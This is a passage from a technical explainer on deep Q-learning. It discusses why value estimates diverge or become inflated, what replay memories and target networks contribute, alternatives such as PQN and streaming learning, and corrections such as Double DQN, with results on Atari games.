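This loop should be most dangerous early in training, when the memory holds the least variety, and the early spikes in the 2018 experiments fit this. Achiam and colleagues also tested their diagnosis with an algorithm, PreQN, that cancels the generalisation between the transitions in each minibatch. PreQN stayed stable without a target network on a standard set of simulated robot-control tasks and performed close to or above the best methods of the time. It needs much more computation per update, and they did not try it on Atari.

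The same loop appears in offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without collecting new data. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) traces divergence there to "self-excitation", in which raising the estimate for a recorded action also raises the estimate for the next action by enough to increase the original error. An online agent such as DQN has some protection because it will probably try an action it overrates, and the disappointing result goes into the memory.

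### What the convergence proofs cover

Most proofs concern linear approximators, where the mathematics is simpler. Chen and colleagues trace the divergence of linear Q-learning to a mismatch between two ways of measuring error. Learning with an approximator alternates between two operations. A Bellman update computes new targets, and a fit finds the weights that come closest to them. The Bellman update shrinks the largest error, but the fit minimises the average squared error and may enlarge the largest error in the process. Repeating the two operations can therefore make the estimates grow, even though each reduces error by its own measure.

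They illustrate this with two states, two actions and a single weight, where each round of updating and fitting multiplies a positive weight by 1.2γ and adds 1. For γ above 5/6 the weight grows without bound, even when a target network holds the targets fixed during each fit. Their remedy, truncation, caps each estimate at 1/(1 − γ), the largest return possible when no reward exceeds 1, before using it in a target. They prove that linear Q-learning with both a target network and truncation ends up close to the true values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action.

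The error bound includes the approximator's worst error in fitting a single Bellman update, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, so a stable algorithm can still be very inaccurate. The proof does not apply to DQN, which clips rewards and TD errors but does not truncate the next-state estimates. Chen and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

An earlier proof in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) relies on projection, which pulls the weights back whenever they leave a region of fixed size. It also requires a penalty on large weights and slow updates to the target network. Chen and colleagues object that these changes in effect solve a problem with a much smaller discount factor, so the algorithm misses the correct values even when the approximator is a table.

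Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) proved in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* that the weights of linear Q-learning stay within a bounded region without such modifications if the agent chooses actions by a smoothed version of the ε-greedy rule. Their proof builds on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn. In their test on Baird's counterexample, the weights remained stable for 1,500 steps. Unlike Baird's agent, which ignores its estimates when it acts, theirs mostly follows them, and this probably keeps the data closer to on-policy.

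Staying bounded is much weaker than converging to the right values. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) proves that convergence cannot be guaranteed in general under either an ε-greedy policy or a smoothed one. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example with one state and one action in which repeated updating and fitting converges but Q-learning diverges. Q-learning's step size is too large for the feature, so each step multiplies the weight by −4. In another example, Q-learning reaches the answer in one step while repeated updating and fitting diverges, so a proof about one procedure need not apply to the other.

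### Proofs for neural networks

The proofs for neural networks rest on conditions that DQN did not meet. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes the behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation as "not yet fully understood theoretically". In 2020, Pan Xu and Quanquan Gu proved that Q-learning with a sufficiently wide network finds the optimal policy, but their proof assumes that the agent already collects its data with a near-optimal policy. Chen and colleagues argue that assumptions of this kind can hold only when the discount factor is extremely small.

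Very wide networks are easier to analyse because the grid K hardly changes during training, and at infinite width it stays constant. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, used this limit to derive an exact formula for how the estimates evolve when minibatches change and targets stay frozen for a while, as in the 2015 agent. They tested it only on a small grid world where every action has a predictable result. A constant K also means that the network's features stay essentially the same as at random initialisation, so this theory leaves out the feature learning that set DQN apart from its linear predecessors.

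The analysis by Settai and colleagues allows the features to change. They studied a two-layer network in the limit of infinite width, with random noise added to the weights and a penalty on large weights. With fixed targets, the noise and penalty together would make the weights settle at a certain rate. They proved that learning converges when this rate exceeds a measure of how strongly the targets react to changes in the weights. The result extends to soft Q-learning, an off-policy method that replaces the maximum in the target with a smooth approximation.

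The noise and the penalty that stabilise learning also move the learned values away from the true ones, by an amount that Settai and colleagues bound. They offer no guarantee for networks of finite width, training in discrete steps, or gradients from random minibatches, all of which DQN uses. They also tested ordinary finite networks on miniature versions of Asterix and Breakout, estimating the values of a fixed policy. In Asterix, the unmodified method's TD error fell at first and then climbed, and the penalty largely prevented the climb. In Breakout, the unmodified method was already stable, and the penalty made little difference.

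## What do experience replay and the target network do, and are they needed?

The convergence proofs do not explain why DQN worked. Mnih and colleagues credited its success to two additions to plain Q-learning, the replay memory and the target network. Both have drawbacks, and several research groups have since trained Q-networks without one or both.

### What the replay memory buys

Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for storing transitions. The agent can train on each transition several times. Random draws from different games and moments make a minibatch's average gradient less noisy than a run of similar frames would. Replay also weakens the feedback loop between the policy and its training data, because the memory mixes transitions from many past versions of the agent. The 2015 agent's million transitions span about 18 hours of play, so an hour of new behaviour replaces only about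 5% of them.

Replay also requires an off-policy learning rule such as Q-learning. Sarsa would learn the value of an outdated policy from old transitions, because its target uses the next action the agent took. The Q-learning target does not depend on that action.

The replay memory takes up space and delays learning. The network trains on 32 of a million stored transitions after every fourth action, so a new transition is first used after about 125,000 actions on average, which is more than two hours of play. Old transitions also make learning more off-policy.

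### What the target network buys

The 2015 argument for the target network is that, without one, an update can shift its own target. The screens before and after an action look alike, so an update that raises the estimate for the first often raises the estimates for the second too. The target is computed from the second screen's estimates, so it moves away as the network approaches it. Computing targets from an older copy of the network delays this effect.

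In the two-state example, the estimates are w for the first state and 2w for the second, all rewards are zero, and the program trains only on the first state. Let w⁻ be the frozen copy of the weight. The target is γ · 2w⁻, which is fixed between copies, so w moves towards it and stops there. The program then copies w into w⁻ and repeats. Each copy therefore multiplies the weight by 2γ, or 1.98 when γ is 0.99, so the weight still diverges.

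With a step size of 0.1 and the frozen copy refreshed every 100 updates, w still grows without limit, by about 930-fold in the first 1,000 updates. Without the frozen copy, it would grow more than 10⁴⁰-fold over the same period.

Training on both states equally can still make the weight diverge. The value of w that best fits both targets is 1.2γ · w⁻, so the weight grows whenever γ is above 5/6. The threshold is the same without a target network, so freezing the targets changes how fast this example diverges, but not whether it does.

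In a real network, delaying updates to the targets can still help, because it gives the agent time to collect data that correct an inflated estimate. In 2018 tests by van Hasselt and colleagues, taking targets from an older copy of the network cut the rate of soft divergence from 61% to 14%.

The target network slows learning. If the program copies the network every 10,000 updates, the 2015 agent's 12.5 million updates would allow 1,250 copies. If the network did not generalise at all, the value of a reward could spread back by only one action per copy, or at most 1,250 actions (83 seconds of play) in the whole of training.

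### Switching them off

The 2015 study tested both components by training agents with and without each of them, on the same five games and under the same conditions as its linear network. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rounded scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
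| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay alone raised the score more than the target network alone on every game except Seaquest. On Breakout, replay alone raised the score 80-fold, while the target network alone raised it from 3 to 10. Adding the target network to replay raised the score by 21% to 82% on four games and by a factor of 3.5 on Seaquest. The fourth column corresponds to the 2013 agent, which had replay but no target network.

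The comparison probably overstates the full agent's advantage. Mnih and colleagues varied only the learning rate in the test. They had chosen the other settings for an agent with both components, on a set of games that included three of these five. A buffer-free agent might have needed a different network or optimiser, and later work supports this.

### How large should the memory be?

The million-transition memory became a convention that few researchers questioned. A larger memory holds experience that is both more varied and older. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) separated these two effects in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*. They measured a transition's age by the number of gradient updates since the agent produced it. The 2015 agent makes one update per four actions, so its oldest transitions are 250,000 updates old.

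They varied the memory's capacity and the age of its oldest transition independently in the Rainbow agent, on 14 games with three runs each. The table shows the median percentage change in score from the standard settings.

| Transitions stored | Oldest is 25 million updates old | 2.5 million | 250,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −74.9 | −78.1 | −70.0 | −31.9 |
| 316,000 | −76.6 | −73.9 | −57.4 | +12.4 |
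| 1 million | −77.4 | −56.8 | 0 | +16.9 |
| 3.2 million | −72.1 | −16.7 | +13.0 | not run |
| 10 million | −54.6 | +28.7 | +18.3 | not run |

Scores generally rise with the memory's capacity and fall with the age of its contents. But Fedus and colleagues fixed the number of updates, not the amount of play, so the agents with large, fresh memories also played many more frames. With a capacity of 10 million transitions and an age of 250,000 updates, the agent played ten times as much as the standard one. A fairer comparison uses the three settings that keep one update per four actions. Their results are −31.9% at a capacity of 100,000, 0 at 1 million and +28.7% at 10 million, so Rainbow does benefit from a larger memory, even though the contents are older.

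Keeping old data sometimes helps. When the replay buffer held 10 million transitions, reducing the age of its oldest data from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the median gain. Fedus and colleagues traced the drop to Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Rewards are rare in both games, and agents trained only on recent play did not seem able to find them.

For DQN, by contrast, a tenfold larger memory changed the score by only +0.1% at the same replay ratio and −0.4% when the age of the oldest data stayed the same. To find out which part of Rainbow made the difference, Fedus and colleagues added its components to DQN one at a time, on 20 games, and also removed them from Rainbow one at a time. Only multi-step targets, which contain several real rewards, mattered. DQN gained from the larger memory when they were added, and Rainbow stopped gaining when they were removed. Prioritised sampling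 made no significant difference, though it might seem well suited to searching a larger memory.

This is odd, because multi-step targets are poorly suited to old data. A three-step target includes the rewards that followed two further actions chosen by an older version of the agent, without correcting for how the agent has changed since. Yet Fedus and colleagues found that multi-step targets helped even in the most off-policy case, where a new agent learns only from another agent's 200 million recorded frames.

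They tested two explanations for why DQN benefits from a larger memory when it uses multi-step targets. The first is that a multi-step target multiplies its estimate by a smaller number (γ³ instead of γ), which should make divergence less likely. But when they gave DQN one-step targets with the same smaller multiplier, a larger memory still did not help. The second is that sums of several rewards are noisier, and a large, varied memory dampens the noise. Removing sticky actions, which made the games less random, reduced the gain from a larger memory but did not eliminate it. So noise explains part of the effect, and the rest has no agreed explanation.

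### Many games at once

The replay memory decorrelates data by mixing different times, and playing many copies of a game at once also decorrelates data, by mixing different situations at the same moment. Silver's *Tutorial*, a set of slides by one of the DQN authors, already listed parallel play, as used in A3C, as a "viable alternative to experience replay". A3C learns a policy as well as values, and such methods dominated parallel training for years.

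Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, brought the idea back to Q-learning with an algorithm they call PQN, for parallelised Q-network. It has no target network and no large replay memory, and it works as follows:

1. Play a number of copies of the game in parallel for a few steps each, with the ε-greedy rule.
2. Compute a target for every transition in this short stretch of play.
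3. Shuffle the transitions into minibatches and take gradient steps on them, possibly going over them more than once.
4. Discard the transitions and play on with the updated network.

PQN always learns from data collected by its current policy or one a few updates old. It is still off-policy, because the agent sometimes explores at random while the targets are computed as if it always took the action with the highest estimated value. But the data match the policy being learned more closely than data from a replay memory that spans 18 hours of play.

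Its targets are λ-returns, which blend one-step and multi-step targets. Starting from the end of the stretch, the program works backwards:

R_t = r_t + γ · [ λ · R_{t+1} + (1 − λ) · maxₐ′ Q(s_{t+1},a′) ]

With λ at 0, the λ-return is the usual one-step target. With λ at 1, it adds up all the rewards to the end of the stretch and bootstraps only there. Suppose the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 2.5, γ is 0.99, and the λ-return already computed for the next step is 3. With λ at 0.65, the target is 1 + 0.99 × (0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 2.5), or about 3.80, compared with 3.475 for one step. In tests on ten Atari games, 0.65 worked best by a clear margin.

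### Layer normalisation in place of a target network

PQN relies on layer normalisation for stability. For each input, the network subtracts the mean of a hidden layer's values from each value and divides by their standard deviation. The layer's output then has about the same overall size, however unusual the screen.

Gallici and colleagues explain why this helps by splitting the instability of temporal-difference learning into an off-policy part and a nonlinear part. If their sum is negative for every direction the weights could change, the average update moves the weights towards a solution, and learning converges.

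If a small change to the weights changes the estimate for the current state by a and the estimate for the next state by b, the off-policy part is the average of γab − a² over the training data. In the two-state example, raising w by 1 changes the first state's estimate by 1 and the second's by 2, so the off-policy part is 2γ − 1, the expression that made w grow.

With on-policy data, the next states have the same distribution as the current states, so b is on average no larger than a, and the off-policy part, γab − a², is negative. With off-policy data, b can be arbitrarily large. But γab − a² cannot exceed (γb/2)² for any value of a, so limiting b also limits the off-policy part. Layer normalisation limits b for the last layer's weights, wherever the data come from, because it limits the size of the features those weights multiply. A modest penalty on large weights is then enough to make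 the off-policy part negative.

The nonlinear part is the average product of the TD error and the curvature of the network's output with respect to its weights. It is zero for a linear approximator. In a sufficiently wide network the curvature is close to zero, and Gallici and colleagues show that this still holds with layer normalisation.

Their theorem shows that a network with layer normalisation and the penalty meets the convergence condition once it is wide enough, but it does not give the width needed for a particular game. It assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes DQN's rectifier. It also assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region and that the data come from a fixed distribution, whereas PQN's data change as its policy changes. Even when training converges, the learned values need not be close to the true ones. Still, the theorem covers nonlinear networks trained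 on off-policy data without a target network, a combination that earlier proofs had not handled.

In Baird's counterexample, where the unmodified method diverges, layer normalisation and the penalty together kept learning stable. Most of the benefit came from normalisation, and the penalty made little difference by itself. In all the other experiments, normalisation alone was enough.

### What PQN achieved

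On ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than the widely used PPO and trained in one hour, while PPO took 2.5. It also beat Double DQN and a version with prioritised replay in the same number of frames, using about 780,000 gradient updates compared with their 12.5 million.

On the full set of 57 games, PQN needed 100 million more frames than Rainbow to match its median score. But PQN was roughly 50 times faster, taking about an hour and a half per game where Rainbow takes about three days. PQN reached human level on 40 games. It did worst mainly on games that are hard to explore, which Gallici and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the ε-greedy rule.

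PQN's speed-up is in computing time, but it needed somewhat more frames of play than Rainbow. Gallici and colleagues ran each Atari game only three times, so small differences between methods mean little.

The most direct test of replay added a standard memory of a million transitions to PQN, which already used parallel play and layer normalisation. The final score was the same, but training took about six times as long, probably because the program kept fetching random items from about 30 gigabytes of data. Removing layer normalisation lowered the scores considerably. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output across the minibatch, could also lower them when used throughout the network.

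Dropping the replay memory matters more outside Atari. In simulations with 20 or more agents, the memory has to store every agent's observations and can fill a typical 10-gigabyte graphics card. PQN learned the hardest of these team tasks in about ten minutes, while QMix, a standard multi-agent method that uses replay, took an hour.

PQN mainly requires an environment that a computer can run in many copies. It can learn with just a few copies, but it improves with more. A simulator can easily be copied, whereas a single robot or live service produces only one stream of experience.

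### One transition at a time

Streaming learning deals with that case by updating the network once on each transition as it arrives and then discarding the transition, as Q-learning did in its original form. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested existing methods under this rule. They cut DQN's memory to one transition and trained it on 58 Atari games for 200 million frames each. Even when they picked the best of 30 settings for each game, the median score stayed close to random play. DQN kept its target network in this test, so the result agrees with the 2015 ablation, where a target network without replay achieved little on most games.

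Plain Q-learning with a deep network also failed. When Elsayed and colleagues gave DQN progressively larger replay memories, the median score stayed poor at small and moderate sizes and recovered only at large ones, though it did not rise steadily.

Their own method, Stream-Q, learns without a memory, minibatches or a target network. Three changes to plain Q-learning make up for them:

- **Scaled signals.** The program keeps a running mean and variance of each input and a running variance of the discounted rewards, and uses them to bring both to a standard scale. In a minibatch, averaging softens the effect of one extreme transition, but a streaming agent has nothing to average it with.
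- **Stable features.** The network uses layer normalisation, and most of its connections start at zero, so that early in training an update for one screen disturbs the estimates for unrelated screens less.
- **Limited updates.** The optimiser divides each weight's change by the largest recent change for that weight. However surprising the transition, no weight can move further than the step size.

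Stream-Q also uses an eligibility trace, a running sum of recent gradients in which older ones fade. Each TD error therefore changes the estimates for preceding screens as well as the latest one. This spreads a reward back over many actions, as λ-returns do, but without storing any transitions.

With the same settings for every game, Stream-Q far outperformed the other streaming methods, and Elsayed and colleagues report that their streaming methods often matched methods that use stored batches. Stream-Q also learned Pong from pixels on a microcontroller, which is far too small to hold a 7-gigabyte replay memory. Stream-AC, a related agent that also learns a policy, kept recovering when the friction of a simulated robot's floor changed back and forth. PPO and SAC, which learn from stored experience, did not keep up. Elsayed and colleagues point out that stored experience can become outdated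 when conditions change.

Streaming uses each transition for only one update, which is a problem where experience is scarce. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning in Robotics* (2026) notes that streaming agents have learned from scratch to reach with a robot arm and to steer a Roomba vacuum cleaner, but that they learn to walk on four legs or handle objects much less efficiently. It proposes first training the policy in parallel simulation with ordinary batches, then adapting it with streaming. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the sensitivity of single updates by setting the step size according to how far the network's output should move, instead of how far the weights should.

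### Keeping the target network but using it better

Most value-based agents still have a target network. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) describe it as the de facto standard and try to reduce its drawback, the lag in its estimates. They first measured this lag in DQN on four simplified Atari games. In 97.8% of their snapshots between copies, the current network was closer to the next target network than the existing target network was. The current network is therefore a good guide to where the targets will be after the next copy.

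Their method uses this to choose which transitions to train on. It draws more transitions than it needs and computes two TD errors for each, one with the target network and one with the current network. It keeps the transitions on which the two errors agree most closely. The network still trains towards the target network's values, which avoids the old feedback loop because the current network's estimates never enter the targets.

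Suppose the estimate is 3.0 and the target network gives a target of 3.475, for an error of +0.475. If the current network would give a target of 3.6, both targets would raise the estimate and the target network's would raise it less, so the transition gets the full score of 1. If the current network would give 3.2, the target network's target is probably too high, and the score is 0.42. If the current network would give 2.8, its target would lower the estimate while the target network's would raise it. The score is then 0.23, and the program will probably leave this transition for later, when the target network has caught up.

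Pleiss and colleagues report a median gain of 38% on ten Atari games, with less than 4% more computing time. That figure compares each agent's peak score, so a collapse later in training would not affect it. The method needs a target network and a replay memory from which to draw the extra transitions, so it suits agents that already have both.

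## Why are DQN's value estimates too high?

Every DQN target contains the network's highest value estimate for the next state. These estimates have errors, and the highest one is more likely to be too high than too low. The targets are therefore too high on average, even when the errors in the individual estimates average out to zero. A target network does not remove this bias, because DQN still takes the maximum over that network's imperfect estimates.

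### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, and −1 only when both estimates are −1, so it averages 0.5.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the overestimate in a simple case. If m actions have the same true value, and their errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. The errors are m random points on a line of length 2ε, and they divide it into m + 1 gaps with the same average length, 2ε/(m + 1). The highest error is one gap below ε, so its average is ε − 2ε/(m + 1), which equals ε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

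If 18 actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors spread uniformly between -1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 17/19 on average, or about 0.895. DQN's target multiplies the highest estimate by the discount factor of 0.99, so the target is too high by about 0.89 on average.

Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier states. If the estimates for one state are 0.886 too high, the target for the state before it inherits 0.99 × 0.886 and gains another 0.886 from its own maximum, so it is 1.76 too high. After 100 such steps the excess is about 56, and it levels off at 0.886/(1 − 0.99), or about 89. With clipped rewards, true values cannot exceed 100, so an excess of 89 would push the estimate for any state truly worth more than about 11 past that limit and into soft divergence.

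The figure of 89 is a worst case. It assumes that all 18 actions are equally good in every state, that the errors are independent and as large as ±1 after every update, and that the game never ends. The end of a game limits the bias because the last target contains no estimate. Errors of ±0.1 would give 8.9. If one action is so much better than the rest that the errors can't change which action has the highest estimate, the bias disappears.

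Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in games, where often only a few moves are good. Their reasoning fits chess better than Atari, where the agent acts 15 times a second and a single choice rarely matters much. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement on Seaquest, where the average action value was 15 but the gap between the best and second-best actions averaged only 0.04, which even small errors can hide.

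The errors can arise even when the game has no randomness. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed this with ten actions whose true values were identical in each state and changed smoothly across states. They fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a few states, leaving out different states for each action. The highest of the ten fitted curves was above the true values almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sampled value but was less accurate between them, and the overestimates grew. A large network can therefore overestimate values even in a deterministic game.

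"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" proves a bound that does not need independent errors. If all m actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have an average square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

The maximum in the Q-learning target often selects estimates that are too high and rarely selects ones that are too low, so overestimates affect other states more often than underestimates do. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate convergence rates for the two kinds of error, with a sharper analysis for underestimates. Lee notes that this is a difference between upper bounds, so it may not appear in a particular training run.

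### When inflation changes the agent's choices

Overestimating every action's value by the same amount doesn't change how the agent ranks the actions, but overestimating some more than others can. If the estimates for four actions are 2.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5, adding 0.6 to the first estimate alone raises it to 2.6, and the agent switches from the second action to the first, which is worse.

An experiment with roulette shows both cases. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) gave a Q-learning agent that stored its values in a table 170 ways to bet $1 and one action that ends the game. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best choice is to leave. After 100,000 updates of every action, with a standard schedule for the step size, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The bets were overestimated almost equally, so their ranking hardly changed. But leaving has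 no next state and therefore no maximum in its target, so its value stayed at $0, and an agent that chose the action with the highest value would never stop betting.

Overestimation can also make an agent put off reaching its goal. Thrun and Schwartz considered a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. With five equally good actions and errors of up to 0.3, each maximum is 0.2 too high on average. At a discount factor γ of 0.9, the last move has a value of 1, and the move before it gets a target of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The agent then values being two moves from the goal more than being one move away. In this worst case, learning fails whenever γ is above 0.83. With 18 actions and DQN's γ of 0.99, the errors would have to stay below about 0.011 to avoid this failure.

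In their test with a simulated robot that had to drive around an obstacle, their best learning method failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One of the neural networks often overestimated its targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. DQN learned many Atari games with γ at 0.99, so the worst case is evidently not typical.

Researchers sometimes inflate value estimates on purpose, giving a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried so that it will try them. This is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Overestimation instead comes from the updates themselves and can persist in actions the agent has tried many times, as it did with the roulette bets.

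### Choosing with one network, evaluating with another

The bias arises because the same errors affect both which action looks best and how good it looks. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010 to fix this, keeps two tables and trains them on different transitions. To update one table, the program uses that table to choose the best next action and the other table to estimate that action's value. In the two-action example, whichever action the first table picks, the second table's error is as likely to be −1 as 1, so the average estimate is 0, the correct value.

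Double Q-learning can underestimate when the actions differ in value. The first table sometimes picks an action that is not the best, and the second table then gives an unbiased estimate of that action's lower value. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) warns that this underestimation could leave learning stuck at suboptimal values, and proposes a lower limit on the estimates to prevent it.

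An algorithm can also play better without estimating values much more accurately. On a small grid with random rewards, van Hasselt found that Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was not much closer to the true value than Q-learning's.

Double DQN applies the idea to DQN without adding a network. The current network chooses the next action, and the target network evaluates it:

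y = r + γ · Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;θ); θ⁻)

Here θ⁻ means the target network's weights, and argmax means the action with the highest value. In the earlier worked update, the reward was 1 and the next-state estimates were 2.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Suppose these come from the target network, and the current network gives 2.6, 2.4, 1.1 and 0.4 for the same actions. DQN uses the highest of the target network's estimates, 2.5, so its target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 3.475. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the first action and the target network values it at 2.0, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. If both networks prefer the same action, the two methods give the same target.

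### Measuring the inflation

To measure overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the returns the agent predicted with the returns it received. At intervals during training, they ran the agent for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest action value it estimated in each state it visited. After training, they ran the best version of the agent and calculated the discounted return it received from each state onward. If the estimates were unbiased, their average at the end of training should match the average return.

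DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so far that van Hasselt and colleagues had to plot them on a logarithmic scale, and scores fell as the rise began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to its returns, and its learning was more stable. Because both agents learn off-policy with the same network and replay memory, van Hasselt and colleagues blamed the drop in scores on overestimation and not on the deadly triad. DeepMind tests of 336 variants, which they reported in 2018, partly support this explanation. Choosing the next action with an older network, but still evaluating it with the current one, cut the rate of soft divergence from 61% to 33%.

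The table gives human-normalised scores over the 49 games from two tests. The first kept the idle starts and five-minute limit of the 2015 study. In the second, the agent took over from 100 different points in a human expert's games and played for up to 30 minutes, which makes memorised sequences less useful.

| Test | Summary | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle starts | Median | 93.5% | 114.7% | not run |
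| Idle starts | Mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | not run |
| Human starts | Median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts | Mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The untuned Double DQN used settings chosen for DQN, which makes its lead over DQN more convincing. The tuned version copied the network a third as often, because just after each copy the two networks are identical and Double DQN behaves exactly like Q-learning. The tuned version also explored less and changed the output layer slightly, so not all of its extra gain comes from lower estimates.

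With idle starts, Double DQN scored higher than DQN on 30 games and lower on 18, and neither scored at all on Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN raised the score from 233% to 617% on Road Runner and from 70% to 180% on Asterix, but lowered it from 63% to 21% on Centipede. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though its value estimates were slightly too high. Double DQN later became one of the six improvements in Rainbow.

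### Two networks that are still too alike

The target network is an old copy of the current one, so an action that the current network overrates is likely to be overrated by the copy too. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated on 56 of 57 Atari games, the exception being Montezuma's Revenge.

Deep Double Q-learning returns to the 2010 method and trains two sets of action values. The sets share every layer except the output layer, and each has its own target copy. To update the first set, the program chooses the next action with the first set's target copy and evaluates it with the second's. To update the second set, it swaps the roles of the two copies. The sets train on different minibatches from the same memory, and the agent acts on the average of their values.

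Across the 57 games, with five runs each, Deep Double Q-learning beat Double DQN on 47 and overestimated less on 42. Its interquartile mean score was 31% higher, and training took 11% longer. The comparison was fair because the baseline was the tuned Double DQN with a newer optimiser.

Deep Double Q-learning updates the network half as often as Double DQN, which might by itself have slowed the growth of the errors. To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues doubled its updates, and it still overestimated less than Double DQN, although its scores fell. They also halved Double DQN's updates, which did not raise its scores.

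They then made the two sets more independent. Giving each its own complete network lowered the estimates further, often below the true returns, but the lead over Double DQN shrank from 31% to 23%. Adding separate replay memories lowered the estimates again and substantially hurt the scores. Each network then learns from only half the data and loses the benefit of shared features, which may hurt the scores more than the remaining bias does. On at least five games, Deep Double Q-learning scored higher without overestimating less, so lower estimates cannot explain all of its gains.

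### Sharing value across actions

The 2026 paper by Nagarajan and colleagues reduces overestimation without changing the target. They observed that the action values in a state are usually close together and far from zero. In Seaquest, for example, they averaged 15. A Q-network's outputs start near zero, and DQN's updates raise the estimate for one action at a time, so the network has to learn nearly the same large value separately for every action.

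Their mean-expansion layer sits at the end of the network and has no weights to learn. The network outputs a number zₐ for each action, and the layer adds a multiple k of their average:

Q(s,a) = zₐ + k · mean(z)

Nagarajan and colleagues usually set k to the number of actions. With 18 actions, the network can then give every action a value of 15 by outputting about 0.79 for each, because 0.79 × 19 is about 15. The layer leaves the differences between actions unchanged.

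The layer also spreads each update across all of a state's actions. If the values are stored in a table, an update that raises the chosen action's value by 21 units raises each of the other 17 by 20. A single lucky result therefore does little to push one action ahead of the rest.

Nagarajan and colleagues added the layer to DQN and trained it five times on each of 57 games. DQN overestimated on every game, and the layer reduced the overestimation on every game. On most games, it also widened the gap between the values of the best two actions, relative to the size of those values. The agent with the layer reached DQN's best interquartile mean score in less than 40% of the training time. But if k is too large, performance drops sharply.

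They suggest that spreading the error reduces extreme rises in the highest value, but say they lack a full explanation. They expect the layer to work alongside Double DQN because the two methods change different parts of the algorithm.

### A loop around rewarded actions

Noise may not be the only cause of the high estimates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a feedback loop that starts with a reward. Suppose the agent fires, scores a point, and arrives in a state whose screen looks nearly the same. Each action has its own weights in the last layer, so raising the value of firing in the first state also raises it in the second, but changes the other actions' values much less. Firing may then become the highest-valued action in the second state. The target for the first state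 includes the inflated value of firing again, so the next update raises the value of firing in both states further.

In the extreme case, the two values rise together and the program replays the same transition over and over. Each update then sets Q to r + γQ, which settles at

Q = r/(1 − γ)

With a reward of 1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 100, which is also the highest value possible with clipped rewards. At that limit, the network values a single point as if the agent could score it again at every step forever. Starting from an estimate of 3, the value would reach about 64 after 100 such updates.

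Double DQN may not break this loop. Both of its networks have learned from the same rewarded transition, so they are likely to overrate the same action.

Chen and colleagues looked for the loop in the game Alien. In each minibatch of 32 transitions, they counted how often the best-rated action in the next state was the action the agent had just taken. With 18 actions, chance would give about 1.8 matches. The count stayed above that throughout training. This fits their account but doesn't prove it, because an agent running down a corridor often has good reason to keep going the same way, and the count includes unrewarded transitions as well as rewarded ones.

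Chen and colleagues ran a better test by breaking the self-reinforcing loop. For every transition with a positive reward, they barred the target from using the same action again. This clearly raised the score on Alien. On Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout it made less difference, and sometimes the agent without the rule did slightly better. They suggest that where rewards are rare, some self-reinforcement helps the agent learn from them. The rule also makes the target too low when repeating the action is the best move.

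Their complete algorithm had an interquartile mean of 107% on Atari 100k, slightly above its strongest rival's 105%. But it also uses a group of networks and resets layers whose weights have become unbalanced, a problem they link to networks losing the ability to learn, so the result is weak evidence about the loop itself.

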